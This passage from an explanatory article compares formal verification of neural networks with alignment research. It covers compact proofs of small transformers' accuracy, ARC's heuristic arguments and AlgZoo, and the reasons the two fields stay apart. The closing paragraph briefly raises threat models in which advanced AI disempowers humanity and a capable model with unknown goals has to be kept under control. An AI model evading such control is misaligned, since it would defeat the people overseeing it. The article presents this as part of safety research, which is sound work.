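Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that used different amounts of this knowledge, and measured each proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute its bound. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. A shorter proof, which they call cubic, checks only inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other. To cover the input 10, 20, 50, 30, for example, it checks inputs such as 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30. If the network is right on all of these, a property of softmax ensures it is also right on the original input. The remaining "sub-cubic" proofs simplify the network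 further, for instance by treating the attention scores as if they depended only on the size of each number.

| Proof | Operations, approximately | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the "mean+diff" trick | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running the model on every input and loses less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter loses a further 25 points.

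When two terms depend on the same variable, bounding them separately can give a loose bound. The mean+diff trick addresses this problem, which also affects interval arithmetic. Suppose y lies between 0 and 1, z lies between −1 and 1, and the goal is a lower bound on the sum of y and −y + 0.1z. Bounding the terms separately gives 0 − 1.1 = −1.1, because the first term is smallest at y = 0 and the second at y = 1. The trick moves the second term's average over z, which is −y, into the first term. The y's then cancel, leaving only 0.1z, and the bound becomes −0.1, which is the true minimum.

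The savings grow with input length. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof established an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

The shortest proofs failed because they overestimated how small errors combine. The attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights, and a simple approximation of the product has only a small error. When Gross and colleagues approximated each table separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless. They suspect that larger networks will often have this problem, because there may be no short explanation of why the errors do not add up.

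Alignment researchers may find a bound on average accuracy less useful than a bound on the worst case. With a proved accuracy of 95.31%, the network could still be wrong on nearly 800,000 inputs. If only a few outputs are catastrophic, the proved accuracy would have to be extremely close to 100% to rule them out.

The method may be more useful for testing interpretability research. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it as a way to grade any explanation of how a network works, because a better explanation should give a tighter bound or a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues found some evidence for this. Among proofs that used the same simplification, bounds tended to be tighter for networks that the simplification fitted better. They consider it an open question whether researchers can understand large models well enough for such proofs.

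### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded, has looked for a method that handles accumulating errors better than proof does. A hundred errors of size 1 add up to 100 if they all have the same sign, but typically to about 10 if their signs are random and independent. A worst-case proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless it can rule out the first case.

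Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the idea of a heuristic argument in 2022. Such an argument makes an estimate by treating quantities as independent until someone identifies a connection between them. Each new connection can raise or lower the estimate, so a later argument can overturn an earlier one, which cannot happen to a valid proof.

The worked example from the first section shows the difference. If x1 and x2 are drawn at random from [−1, 1], h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) has a 1 in 32 chance of exceeding 1.5, and so does h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). They never both exceed 1.5, because h1 + h2 is at most 2, but a heuristic estimate that treats them as independent predicts that they will about once in 1,000 draws. This estimate is closer to the truth than interval arithmetic, but it guarantees nothing. An argument that accounted for the shared inputs would correct it.

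Such estimates could be valuable for rare failures. If a model fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests will almost certainly miss the failure, but an estimate based on the weights might not. In 2025 the centre concentrated on the more specific goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computation.

In January 2026 the centre released AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, the largest with 1,408 parameters. The researchers believed that they more or less fully understood one with 32 parameters, but not one with 432. Some competition networks are larger than any of these, and verifiers can prove properties of them without explaining how they work. The centre's task is different and in some ways harder, because an estimate of this kind requires explaining why the network behaves as it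 does.

### Why the fields remain apart

The difference in scale between competition networks and language models is the most obvious explanation, but it cannot be the only one, because alignment researchers also study very small networks when they expect to learn something from them. The transformers in the compact proofs study would be small even by VNN-COMP standards.

Specification is probably the more important obstacle. Verification researchers start with a property that someone can write down, but for many alignment researchers, finding that property is the main problem. A verifier a thousand times faster would not help researchers define harmful advice. It would help more with narrower properties, such as whether a small safety filter can miss a known kind of request.

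The fields also publish in different places. Dickson's essay and the replies appeared on LessWrong and related forums, while verification groups need papers at conferences such as CAV and NeurIPS. This reduces citations between the fields, so reference lists may make them look further apart than they are. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* now combine verification with interpretability, which previously only the compact proofs project did.

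Funding probably reinforces the separation. Military and civilian science agencies pay for much of the verification research, whereas the Alignment Research Center paid for the compact proofs project. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body where David Dalrymple worked when the guaranteed safe AI paper appeared, is an exception. It has funded projects on guaranteed safety, which gives formal methods researchers a reason to work on alignment problems.

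Finally, researchers in the two fields often worry about different dangers. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a car that fails to recognise pedestrians. Dalrymple and colleagues begin with warnings that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival or permanently disempower it. Verifying one component at a time can help with the first problem, but someone worried about a highly capable model with unknown goals may see little value in it unless the component is part of the system that keeps the model under control.
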